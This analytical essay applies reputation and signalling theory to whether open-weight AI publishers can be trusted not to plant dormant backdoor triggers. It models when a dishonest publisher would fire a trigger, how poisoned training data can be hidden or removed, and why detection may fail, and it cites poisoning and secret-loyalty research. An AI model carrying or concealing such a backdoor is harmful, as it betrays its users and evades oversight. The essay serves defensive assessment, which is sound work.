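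Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, illustrate this with a firm that chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always gives the firm 1 more in the current period than high effort does. The customer prefers the customised product only if the chance of high effort is at least one half. If the game is played once, the firm chooses low effort, the customer chooses the standard product, and the firm gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, it would get 2.

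The proof relies on a limit to how often good behaviour can surprise people. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is committed to high effort. Each time they put the chance of high effort at one half or less and then see high effort, their belief that the firm is committed at least doubles. This can happen at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take the belief from 64% to more than 100%. So if the firm always makes a high effort, customers will put the chance of high effort at one half or less in at most six periods.

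*Reputation* (Manea, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses this count to derive a lower bound on the firm's average payoff. If the firm's discount factor is 0.99, the bound in this example is about 1.88, close to the 2 it would earn by commitment. At 0.9, the figure used for the publisher, the bound is only about 1.06. The theorem may therefore guarantee little to a publisher that plans in years and has moderate patience.

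The theorem concerns how the player can behave and what it earns, and doesn't imply that observers learn the player's type. If customers expect even an ordinary firm to make a high effort, high effort gives them no evidence that the firm is committed. Their belief that it is committed can stay at 1% forever while they keep buying the customised product. Users can likewise be right to expect good behaviour from a publisher this year without having learned whether it would betray them for a larger prize. A floor on average earnings also doesn't rule out a single betrayal, because one betrayal hardly changes a patient player's average. The standard model has the same payoffs in every period, so it doesn't cover a player who waits for an exceptional prize.

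The result also depends on what observers can see. Levine and Fudenberg note that it needs changing when different strategies are "observationally equivalent", meaning they look the same from outside. Their sequel, *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), extends the theorem to noisy observation, where the player's guaranteed payoff approaches the commitment payoff if its strategy is "statistically identified by the observed outcomes". Planting nothing and planting a trigger that nobody has yet used or found produce the same outcomes, so a publisher can't earn a reputation for planting nothing in the way it can earn one for causing no visible harm.

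Mailath and Samuelson give a simple case in which the guarantee does not hold. A customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm then chooses its effort. If nobody buys, customers never see how the firm would have behaved, so there is an equilibrium in which they never buy and the firm earns nothing, even though they think it might be committed to high effort. An honest new publisher could face the same problem, since organisations that won't install its models never see how they perform.

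### Whether a reputation can last

A later theorem seems to give users both a warning and some comfort. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player whose actions others see only through noisy signals. The player is either committed to a fixed action or "normal", in which case it does whatever benefits it most. They prove that a normal player can't permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that isn't in its interest. With probability 1, observers eventually become almost certain that it is normal.

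A long record makes each new signal less important. Once customers have seen thousands of mostly good results, one more bad result hardly changes their belief, so a normal firm will make a low effort now and then because it loses almost nothing by doing so. Each lapse does almost no harm to its reputation, but together the lapses make bad results more frequent, and customers gradually work out what kind of firm they are dealing with. If customers could see effort directly, the firm could keep its reputation permanently, because the first lapse would expose it.

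This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which describes what a player can earn, given a starting belief, if it is patient enough. Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and study what happens after a very long time. By then the belief that the player is committed has usually fallen too low for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

If the theorem held for hidden triggers, users would eventually identify an opportunistic publisher from its record. The theorem relies on two assumptions about signals. The first is full support, meaning that every signal is possible whatever the player does. This is plausible for publishers, since even an honest publisher's models write insecure code and may contain a trigger that outsiders planted. If instead a confirmed trigger could come only from a dishonest publisher, one discovery would prove dishonesty, and fear of discovery might keep publishers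 honest indefinitely, provided it was likely enough.

The other assumption, identification, is that with enough observations, people can tell from the frequencies of the signals which action the player has been taking. Cripps and colleagues express this with a matrix in which each action has a column listing the probabilities of the possible signals, and no column may be a linear combination of the others. If nobody can find a dormant trigger, the columns for "plant nothing" and "plant and wait" are identical, and the assumption fails. The theorem then gives no reason to think that users will ever learn which kind of publisher they have.

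If the chance of discovery is tiny but not zero, the columns differ and the assumption holds, but users may learn too slowly for it to matter. Suppose outsiders would find a planted trigger in one release out of a thousand, and an honest publisher never produces a finding. It would take about 2,300 clean releases to cut the odds that the publisher plants triggers in all of them by a factor of ten. The theorem's logic also depends on many small lapses that users can notice. A publisher that behaves well until a single betrayal worth the loss of its good name commits no such lapses.

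Reputations can also last because people look at only part of the record. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, which Mailath and Samuelson describe, customers see only a fixed number of the firm's most recent actions. An opportunistic firm behaves well until every action customers can see is good, then cheats and starts again. Users of open models can look further back because old weights remain available, but an organisation that checks only a publisher's last two or three releases is choosing the same limited view.

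Possible changes in the firm itself can also sustain a reputation. In some of the survey's models, an inept firm may replace a competent one at any time, perhaps after a change of owner. Customers can then never be completely sure that the firm is competent, so a competent firm has a reason to keep proving itself. The same possibility gives an honest publisher a reason to stay honest, but it also makes a clean record from earlier releases weaker evidence about the publisher today.

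### Users who leave, doubt or see only part

Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games that can end permanently, with a probability that depends on what the players do. For example, a government might ban a publisher from its market. Exit can make reputation useless even to a patient player whose every action is visible, because the game may end before the player benefits from good behaviour. Reputation recovers its full value if the player is likely enough to survive for good behaviour to be worthwhile, and if observers who hold the same beliefs about the player treat it in the same way. In the resulting equilibrium, an ordinary player behaves in every period exactly as a player committed to good behaviour would, so observers learn nothing about which type it is.

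The survival condition matters to governments that are thinking of banning foreign models. The threat of a ban for misconduct strengthens a publisher's incentive to behave, but the incentive weakens if the ban may come anyway. If a publisher faces a 30% chance each year of losing its market even when it is honest, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.63. In the running example, L drops to about $340 million, and the threat of lost business deters only gains below about $100 million.

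Customers who can leave may also push an honest firm into hiding bad news. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which some patients need a drastic treatment. A bad doctor always recommends it, so an honest doctor starts to avoid recommending it, even to patients who need it. Patients foresee this and stop coming. Similarly, an honest publisher that finds a trigger planted by outsiders might quietly withdraw the model if users would take disclosure as a confession. Some release histories would then look clean because publishers didn't disclose the triggers they found.

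Sceptical observers can remove the reward for behaving well. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) returns to the firm that chooses high or low effort. Suppose that high effort produces a good result 80% of the time and low effort 40%. If customers believe that a truly committed firm would do slightly better than 80%, then even a firm that always makes a high effort looks to them like an ordinary one. With these numbers, the most a patient firm can earn falls from nearly 2 to 1.5, which is also the most it could earn if everyone knew it was ordinary. Even a tiny error by customers has this effect if it makes commitment a worse explanation of the results than the alternative. Reputation effects survive if some version of commitment still fits what customers see. Organisations that expect an honest publisher to have no security bugs at all could therefore weaken the incentive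 they rely on to keep publishers honest.

The reputation model closest to a hidden trigger is in *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024), where a player's behaviour depends on circumstances others can't see. The player wants to be known for fighting back when it detects an attack and holding back otherwise. Others see how often it fights, but not whether it had detected an attack. If it fights half the time, it may be answering attacks or fighting at random, and only a player that answers attacks deters anyone.

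Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient player can still get the full benefit of its reputation if the strategy it wants to be known for is "confound-defeating". Roughly, such a strategy is better for the player than any other that would look the same to observers. In the example, the condition holds if the player loses less by fighting when it has detected an attack than when it hasn't. Observers can then infer the hidden rule from the player's interests. If the player loses less by fighting when there has been no attack, and observers think it is very probably an ordinary player, reputation is worth almost nothing to it.

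The model applies to publishers only by analogy, because it involves a new private signal in every period rather than a hidden rule in a file. "Plant nothing" and "plant and wait" look the same to users, so they can infer that a publisher plants nothing only if planting would be worse for the publisher. In the earlier example with a 5% annual chance of discovery, planting is worse as long as the publisher puts the chance of a $2 billion opportunity below about 38%. Users can try to raise the chance of discovery, but they would have to guess what opportunities the publisher expects.

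## Models of betrayal: when a good name is worth spending

A dormant trigger may be worth little in most years and a great deal during a war or a banking crisis. Standard reputation models don't include this variation. Other models let the stakes vary from one occasion to the next, so a player can build a good reputation when the stakes are low and exploit it when they are high.

### Friends, enemies and important occasions

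*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser who could be a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. An adviser can show reliability only through actions, so an enemy has a reason to give accurate information for a while. Once the client relies on the adviser, the enemy can mislead the client when something important comes up. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) summarizes the result by saying that such partnerships last until someone exploits the trust for gain.

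As with the chain store, good behaviour is evidence only when the other type might have acted differently. Accurate advice on a trivial matter is therefore not evidence that the adviser is a friend, because an enemy wouldn't be tempted to lie about it. If the client is 90% sure that the adviser is a friend, and thinks an enemy would have a 50% chance of lying on this occasion, accurate advice raises the client's confidence to about 95%. If an enemy would certainly lie, accurate advice proves that the adviser is a friend. A lie proves that the adviser is an enemy, and the adviser can't use its good name again.

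This reasoning assumes that the client soon finds out whether the advice was true. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes a later version by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which even an honest adviser is sometimes mistaken. A bad adviser then sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. A single false statement might be an honest mistake, so it need not end the relationship. Similarly, a publisher whose payload looked like an ordinary bug could use it several times and keep a clean record.

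A client can also try to control how much is at stake. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which one party may secretly be biased and the stakes can be spread over many periods. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and raises them. At each step a biased party is tempted just enough to reveal itself some of the time, so good behaviour gradually builds trust. A ministry might copy this by giving a new model minor tasks first. But the ministry controls only its own stakes, while the publisher weighs a betrayal against its business with every user, so a trial in one office is unlikely to tempt it.

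*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models the same problem with a spy who may or may not be able to read a target's messages. A target that suspects a listener sends some misleading messages, at some loss to itself. A listening spy hides its ability by acting as if it knew nothing, and each round without an attack makes the target less suspicious, so it misleads less. Repeated rounds without an attack therefore don't show that nobody is listening. But once the target stops misleading altogether, a listening spy is certain to attack, so one more round without an attack proves that there was no listener. This result depends on every round being equally important. If the stakes vary, the spy may still be waiting for a more important round.

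Some opportunists never find it worthwhile to exploit their good name. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player that announces what it will do, while others see whether it has kept its word in the past. Even an opportunist can get almost as much as it would by binding itself to its best promises, provided it usually knows in advance which actions will be available. The result supports the view that a good name is worth keeping, but it depends on observers learning each time whether the player kept its promise. Users can't check a promise to plant no hidden triggers in that way.

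### When to use a weapon that may work only once

The closest model to a dormant trigger comes from research on cyber conflict. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, a 2014 paper, ask when someone who can exploit a weakness in a rival's computers should do so. Using the weakness may reveal it, but the rival may also find and fix it while the attacker waits. They call the means of attack a resource and describe it with a few quantities:

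- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it now.
- The discount factor, w, is the same quantity as δ in the previous section.
- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the resource this year. The owner knows this year's stakes, but for later years knows only how likely each level is.
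- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use it.

Write G(T) for the average gain in the years when the stakes reach the threshold, and V for the value of holding the resource. In a year when the stakes are high enough, the owner gains G(T) on average and keeps a resource worth V with probability S, which adds wSV. In any other year it gains nothing and keeps the resource with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

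V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV

V appears on both sides, and solving for it gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

The owner should choose the threshold T that makes V largest. A low threshold means using the resource often for small gains, while a high one means waiting for large gains that may never come.

Axelrod and Iliev find that an owner has more reason to wait when persistence is high, stealth is low, and stakes are very large on rare occasions. They first take stakes from 1 to 6, all equally likely, with w = 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. The owner should use a resource with 10% persistence at once, whatever the stakes, but should save one with 100% persistence until the stakes are at least 4. With persistence fixed at 80%, raising stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an owner who can probably use the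 resource again has less reason to save it. Waiting has no benefit when the stakes never change, as for a thief selling card numbers.

A well-chosen trigger is likely to have the two properties that favour patience, high persistence and low stealth. Only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years were rediscovered independently, which Axelrod and Iliev take to imply a persistence close to 1. A secret string in a file of weights may be even harder to find. The trigger's stealth could be low if the payload is dramatic, since investigators could rerun the suspicious input on their own copy. But Axelrod and Iliev's model only fits a trigger that the publisher can set off when it chooses, not one tied to a future event that it had to guess during training.

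Axelrod and Iliev compare the decision to choosing when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. An important event may be worth waiting for, but the enemy may unmask the agent first. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a formal model of double agents, finds that their position always collapses eventually, partly because the risks of survival compound. But a dormant trigger can survive much longer if nobody examines the weights closely, because it does nothing to arouse suspicion, while an agent has to keep satisfying two suspicious employers.

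Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, fits the model well. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low, and its makers used it promptly. It then went undetected for 17 months. But real attackers don't always follow the model. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early when it halted exports of rare-earth minerals in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of world exports and could probably have kept that leverage for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but importers then invested in other sources, so China could not use the same threat again. A publisher that acted too early would also be easier to catch than the model implies. Even so, Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

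### What five quiet years are worth

An invented example shows how much this warning matters. A publisher holds a trigger, and each year the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 with equal chance. The discount factor is 0.9 and stealth is 0.1, so a publisher that uses the trigger has one chance in ten of being able to use it again. With P = 0.9 and a threshold of 16, the stakes are high enough in one year out of three and the average gain is 24. The value of the trigger is then 8 / (0.19 + 0.24), or about 18.6. The other values follow in the same way:

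| Threshold | Value if P = 1 | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | **22.7** | 17.2 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 21.6 | **18.6** | 11.9 |
| 8 | 18.5 | 17.0 | **12.8** |
| 4 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

If the trigger is certain to survive, the publisher should wait for stakes of 32, which come up once in six years on average. The chance of five years passing without a trigger being used is then (5/6)^5, or about 40%, compared with 100% for an honest publisher. So even if users noticed every use of a trigger, five quiet years would be only 2.5 times as likely with an honest publisher as with one that had planted a trigger. An analyst who started with a 5% suspicion would still have a suspicion of about 2.1%. After ten quiet years, the ratio would be about 6.

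All of that evidence comes from the chance that an occasion worth 32 arose and the publisher let it pass. If the analyst knew that no such occasion arose in the five years, the absence of a betrayal would be no evidence at all. If one did arise, and a trigger would still have worked, the absence would be nearly conclusive evidence that there was no trigger. Asking what the publisher could have gained in those years is therefore more useful than counting them. Outsiders will often find that hard to judge, since a publisher may value a betrayal for reasons its users don't know.

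Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, similarly complain that the model itself defines the stakes too poorly to be of use, because in a tense political climate every situation looks like a high-stakes one. They also object that it has no separate term for what an attacker loses on being discovered, such as the diplomatic harm to the United States after Germany learned that its chancellor's phone had been tapped. In their own model, if gains and losses stay constant or decay steadily, an attacker should attack immediately or never. Waiting makes sense only if the attacker has some reason to expect a better occasion later.

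For a publisher, the missing loss is the damage to its business, which the deterrence condition in the previous section covers. Suppose we add this loss to the example, with each use of the trigger costing the publisher 10 in expected lost business, and P = 0.9. The best threshold rises from 16 to 32. The publisher now betrays its users less often, but the chance that five years pass without a tempting occasion rises from 13% to 40%. Quiet years are therefore weaker evidence that a publisher holds no trigger when it has more to lose.

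### Models that go out of date

A publisher can't rely on a single file for six years if its users replace the model after one year. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in February 2024, Qwen2 in June, Qwen2.5 in September and Qwen3 the following April. At that pace, a publisher waiting for a rare occasion would have to plant its trigger again in a dozen or more releases, each of which gives outsiders a new file to examine. If outsiders had a 2% chance of finding the trigger in each release, independently of the others, they would have about a 22% chance of finding it at least once in twelve releases. At 10% per release, the chance would be 72%. This risk is the best objection to the idea that a publisher would wait years to use its trigger. One discovery would also make people search all the earlier releases.

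Old models stay in use, however. Google released BERT, a small model used mainly for search and for sorting text, in 2018, and its basic version was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2025. Automated downloads inflate such figures, and a model that sorts text is less useful to an attacker than one that writes code. Large chat models probably fall out of use faster. But no publisher can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and an organisation that has spent months testing and approving one has a reason to keep it. Organisations that run private copies seldom announce which version they use, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how long the most sensitive installations last.

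A model can stay in use even longer through its derivatives. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may keep the result after the publisher has moved on, because repeating the work costs money. The original trigger may survive the extra training. If the adapted model's name no longer mentions the first publisher, its owner might not hear a warning about the original.

How far replacement strengthens a clean history depends on *why* a trigger stops being useful. If users simply move on, the trigger lapses unnoticed and the record stays clean. If the publisher plants a new one in each yearly release and its users upgrade, the main threat to the plan is discovery, which would spoil the record. The same persistence can describe either case. Continuing the example, with every use noticed, the chance that a dishonest publisher's record is clean after five years is:

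| Persistence P | Best threshold | If lost triggers lapse unnoticed | If lost triggers are publicly discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 33% | 0.1% |

At P = 0.5, five clean years raise the odds that the publisher is honest by a factor of about 1,000 if testers would have found the lapsed triggers, but by a factor of only 3 if users had merely stopped running the models. A lapsed trigger is no longer a threat, but the publisher that planted it may well plant another.

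A publisher that replants its trigger every year and faces only a 2% annual chance of discovery is in almost the same position as one whose trigger never expires. Its best threshold is still 32, and five clean years favour honesty by a factor of about 2.8. Rapid replacement therefore seriously hinders a patient publisher only if outsiders examine each new release well.

### When the publisher itself changes

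Everything so far assumes that an honest publisher stays honest. But owners sell, founders leave, and new managers may be less scrupulous. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, models a government whose character can change without anyone seeing it. Households decide whether to produce goods. A trustworthy government always takes the same moderate tax, while an opportunistic one can either take that tax or seize everything. In each period, the government has a small chance of switching to the other type.

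If a government's type never changed, a sufficiently patient opportunist would imitate a trustworthy government forever. Phelan shows that even a tiny chance of change can end the imitation, in equilibria where behaviour depends only on how much households currently trust the government. After a seizure, households know that the government was opportunistic, but they still trust it a little because it may have changed since. The opportunist then betrays them at random, because neither certain seizure nor certain restraint would be stable. If households expected it to seize everything, a single period of restraint would give it an excellent reputation, so it would do better to hold back. If they expected restraint from either type, a seizure would do its reputation no harm, so it would seize.

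Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trustworthy government has a 5% chance of becoming opportunistic each period, and vice versa, and that households produce as long as they put the chance of seizure at 20% or less. Just after a seizure, they think there is a 5% chance that the government is trustworthy. Each period without a seizure raises this belief, to 11% after one, 17% after two and about 75% after eight. The chance of a seizure in the next period nevertheless stays at 20%, because as the clean record grows, the government is less likely to be opportunistic, but an opportunistic government is more likely to seize.

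After nine clean periods, the belief reaches about 90%, every household produces, and an opportunist is certain to seize everything. Until then, restraint had earned it more trust, but now more trust would not increase the reward for waiting. If the next period is also clean, the belief rises to 95% and stays there however long the clean record becomes, because the government may have just changed.

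Amador and Phelan (2018), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, find similar behaviour in government borrowing. A government that is free to default borrows exactly as a committed one would, and reveals itself only by defaulting, which it does at random times. Both results depend on the kind of equilibrium or the beliefs assumed. Phelan also describes an equilibrium in which a patient enough opportunist continues to behave well once it has earned full trust, because everyone expects it to and a seizure would return its reputation to where it began.

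A 5% yearly chance that a publisher changes for the worse unseen would likewise limit how much its past releases can reassure users about the next one. Users will often hear about a takeover or a new chief executive, and can then give the earlier record less weight. But they may not hear about a hidden owner. Customers of the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG did not know that two intelligence services had secretly bought it in 1970. Phelan conjectures that if people could see how badly a government needed money, trust would fall before any betrayal, for instance as a fiscal crisis approached. Users can watch a publisher for similar signs, such as a shortage of cash.

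Users of open weights have some protection that Phelan's households lack. When Phelan's government changes, it can seize that year's goods, but a publisher can't alter files its users already hold, even if it changes. A new owner can therefore affect only later releases, unless the previous owner left dormant triggers in earlier ones. In that case, the new owner may inherit the means to use those triggers.

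### Orders from a state

A government can change what a publisher does while its owners and staff stay the same. In China, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The same law requires the intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and the state security agencies. The Chinese government denies using these duties to make companies spy abroad, and Li Keqiang, then premier, said so publicly in 2019. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cooperate extends to building hidden functions into products.

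In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allows a special court to order companies to give technical help with surveillance and keep it secret. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 to let the government direct communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The older All Writs Act lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions. In 2016 the FBI relied on it to demand that Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, which left the limits of the power unsettled.

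China imposes a broader duty to cooperate, and a company there is less able to contest a demand before an independent court. The American powers are more specific and subject to judges, though the surveillance court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. None of these laws mentions model weights, and nobody has publicly shown that either government has ordered a publisher to plant a trigger. A ministry in a third country has much the same practical concern about both governments, because a publisher under a secret order might be unable to warn its users, however honest it had been until then.

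States are also most likely to issue such orders when the stakes are high. In the earlier example the publisher's character and the stakes were separate, but here a crisis could change both at once, so a record from calm years is weak evidence of how the publisher would behave in one. If a government first thought of using the model after a crisis had begun, the publisher would still have to train a new version and the targets would have to install it. An organisation that mainly fears a future order can therefore keep a version released before the crisis and delay upgrading until outsiders have examined the new one, though the older version could also contain a trigger if the government had asked for it years earlier as a precaution.

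## Signalling theory: which acts set an honest publisher apart

A dishonest publisher can keep the same release history as an honest one until betraying users becomes worthwhile. An honest publisher that wants users to believe it therefore has to do something a dishonest one would lose too much by copying. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It reveals whether a publisher is honest because a dishonest publisher would lose more by doing it than an honest one would.

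### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this example doesn't change what they produce. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

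If y* is 1.5, a less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than they would get without it. Only the more productive applicants get the education, which confirms the employer's rule. The same happens for any y* between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

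For a publisher, the cost of an act includes the risk that it exposes a trigger. The reward also differs, because a dishonest publisher can profit from users' trust and then betray it. Suppose greater trust is worth $100 million to an honest publisher and $150 million to one with a trigger. An act that costs $60 million in money and effort is worthwhile for the honest publisher. It deters the dishonest one only if the added risk of exposure brings an expected loss of more than $90 million. If exposure would end the $1.8 billion business from the earlier example, the act would have to raise the chance of exposure by more than five percentage points.

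An act that is merely expensive can even make the wrong publisher look honest. If it cost an honest publisher and a dishonest one $120 million each, only the dishonest one would find it worthwhile.

A dishonest publisher might also respond to a demanding act by leaving the trigger out. Users would then get a clean model but still not know whether the publisher is honest.

Spence calls attributes that people can change "signals" and fixed ones, such as race, "indices". A publisher's home country is close to an index. Even an honest Chinese or American publisher can't send a signal that removes its government's power to issue secret orders.

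### Paying for honesty with a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that no manager values honesty for its own sake and that no court enforces promises. Buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, the firm expects no profit from future sales, so it loses nothing by passing off a cheap product as a good one. It stays honest only if the price includes a premium that is worth more over future sales than the one-time gain from cheating. At 5% interest, a year of cheating must bring in less than 21 times a year's honest profit.

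Such profits attract competitors, and competition leads firms to spend the premium on things they can't resell, such as a sign with the firm's name, a carpet cut to fit the shop, or advertising. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, because a firm that cheats loses the future sales that would have paid for it. Conspicuous spending also shows buyers that the firm has a premium to lose.

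Open-weight publishers charge nothing for downloads, so any premium has to come from related business such as cloud services. Training a model and giving it away is like advertising, because the publisher recovers what it spent only if people keep trusting it. Its chips are a weaker bond because it could sell or repurpose them. The forum post *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1* says businesses can deploy weights from Meta and Mistral because of the makers' reputation and regulation, and because wide adoption would expose certain flaws.

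A bond gives honest and dishonest publishers the same reason to behave, so having one doesn't show which type a publisher is. Klein and Leffler also assume that when a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period. This assumption fails for a dormant trigger, because even the organisation running the model doesn't know it has been cheated.

### Good releases

A clean release history does poorly on Spence's test because it may cost a publisher that plants triggers little more than it costs an honest one. Suppose a good model costs $50 million to train. A publisher that plants a trigger pays the same, plus the cost of preparing some poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report an Anthropic finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Twenty good releases cost either publisher twenty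 times as much as one. The only other difference is the risk that someone finds a trigger, and that risk may be very small.

A trigger could still expose its publisher if it made the model behave oddly in general. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers this possibility for models trained to secretly serve someone's interests. Researchers have found that models trained only on insecure code went on to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. But in two experiments with planted loyalties, the hidden behaviour didn't spread this way. A dishonest publisher can therefore probably release models as good as anyone else's.

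### Publishing the weights

Downloaded copies of a model are a risk to a publisher who has planted a trigger, because they preserve the evidence. Safety researchers usually treat the permanence of these copies as a danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that nobody can ensure every copy receives safety updates.

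The best argument that open release signals honesty is that a company wanting to betray its users could avoid the risk of being caught by keeping the model on its own servers.

Suppose no current method can find a certain trigger, but there is a 50% chance that a new method will expose it in five years. Suppose also that investigators would then have an even chance of showing that the publisher planted it. If the publisher's business is still worth $1.8 billion at that point and its discount factor is 0.9, the expected loss today is 0.9^5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1.8 billion, or about $266 million. That is well above the $90 million of added risk that would put off the dishonest publisher in the earlier example. The result is sensitive to each assumption, though:

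| Change to the example | Expected loss today |
|---|---|
| No change | $266 million |
| The new method arrives after ten years | $157 million |
| The chance that it exposes the trigger is 10% | $53 million |
| The chance of attribution is 10% | $53 million |
| The discount factor is 0.5, so the business is worth $200 million | $1.6 million |
| The publisher expects to have no business left by then | $0 |

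Better detection is plausible. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research meant as groundwork for a practical scanner for open-weight models. But some triggers may stay hidden however good the tools become. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design in which only the trainer holds the secret input. Nobody else can find an input that passes the same test in any practical amount of time, even with a full description of the model. A publisher that could build such a trigger into a language model would face much less risk of exposure from an archive.

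However, that design might make an attack easier to attribute. The secret input can serve as proof of who trained the model, because nobody else could have produced it. If investigators recovered it from a log, the publisher would find it hard to blame someone else.

Ordinary triggers provide no such proof. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out that someone else may have poisoned the data before the developer collected it. This excuse is believable because such poisoning has happened. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Attribution is also less of a threat to a state. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that catching a culprit once is usually enough to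 prevent another attempt, but concedes that this works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute.

The publisher must also still care about its reputation when the new tools arrive. If it plans to use its trigger in the third year and accepts that this will end its business, a discovery in the fifth year does it no further harm. Klein and Leffler similarly find that no premium can keep a firm honest in a period that everyone knows is its last.

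The prospect of later discovery can deter a publisher, but if deterrence fails, the discovery itself may do little for users. In a hypothetical scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, an AI company learns after nine months that attackers have compromised its coding model. Governments and companies must then treat every system updated in those months as suspect.

A publisher may also release open weights because its target will only run a model it can download. If a ministry refuses to send data to outside servers, an attacker that wanted to reach it would have to release the weights and accept the risk that others will keep copies and later find the trigger. A publisher can also release its small models and keep the most capable ones on its own servers, in which case the signal covers only the small models.

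### Publishing the training data and code

The software developer Simon Willison sees closed training data as the root problem, because open weights alone aren't enough to conclusively rule out that a model adds security holes to the code it writes. If a publisher that had planted a trigger released its training data, it would have to either leave the poisoned examples visible or remove them from the published copy.

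A dishonest publisher can fairly easily hide poisoned examples in the training data it releases, or remove them before release. A few hundred documents are a tiny part of a data set too large for anyone to read, and Zingg and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can disguise poisoned examples or even encrypt the behaviour they teach. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that traits can pass from one model to another through training data even after filtering. If the publisher removes the poisoned examples, outsiders can't easily prove it. They would have to retrain the model at great expense, and would almost certainly get slightly different weights even if the publisher had been honest.

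Disclosure also burdens honest publishers. Training data often contains copyrighted or personal material, and publishing it lets anyone search for grounds to sue. Owners of valuable private data are unlikely to let a publisher give it away. An honest publisher that releases everything bears the full burden, while a dishonest one can leave out whatever it likes without looking suspicious, because honest publishers have legal reasons to leave data out too. Some release only lists of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change.

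Publishing the code does more to expose a publisher that plants behaviour by manipulating the choice or order of training data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that the publisher could also commit to a data set in advance by publishing its fingerprint, then let a public source of random numbers determine the selection and order. A dishonest publisher might then have to plant more poisoned examples so that enough were selected, which could make them easier to find. But outsiders would still need a way to confirm that the publisher had trained on that selection.

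### Training that outsiders can reproduce

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn provide that confirmation for a small model in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips use different orders, and over a training run the discrepancies lead to different weights. The team fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, so anyone can rerun one of about 81,000 training steps on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit.

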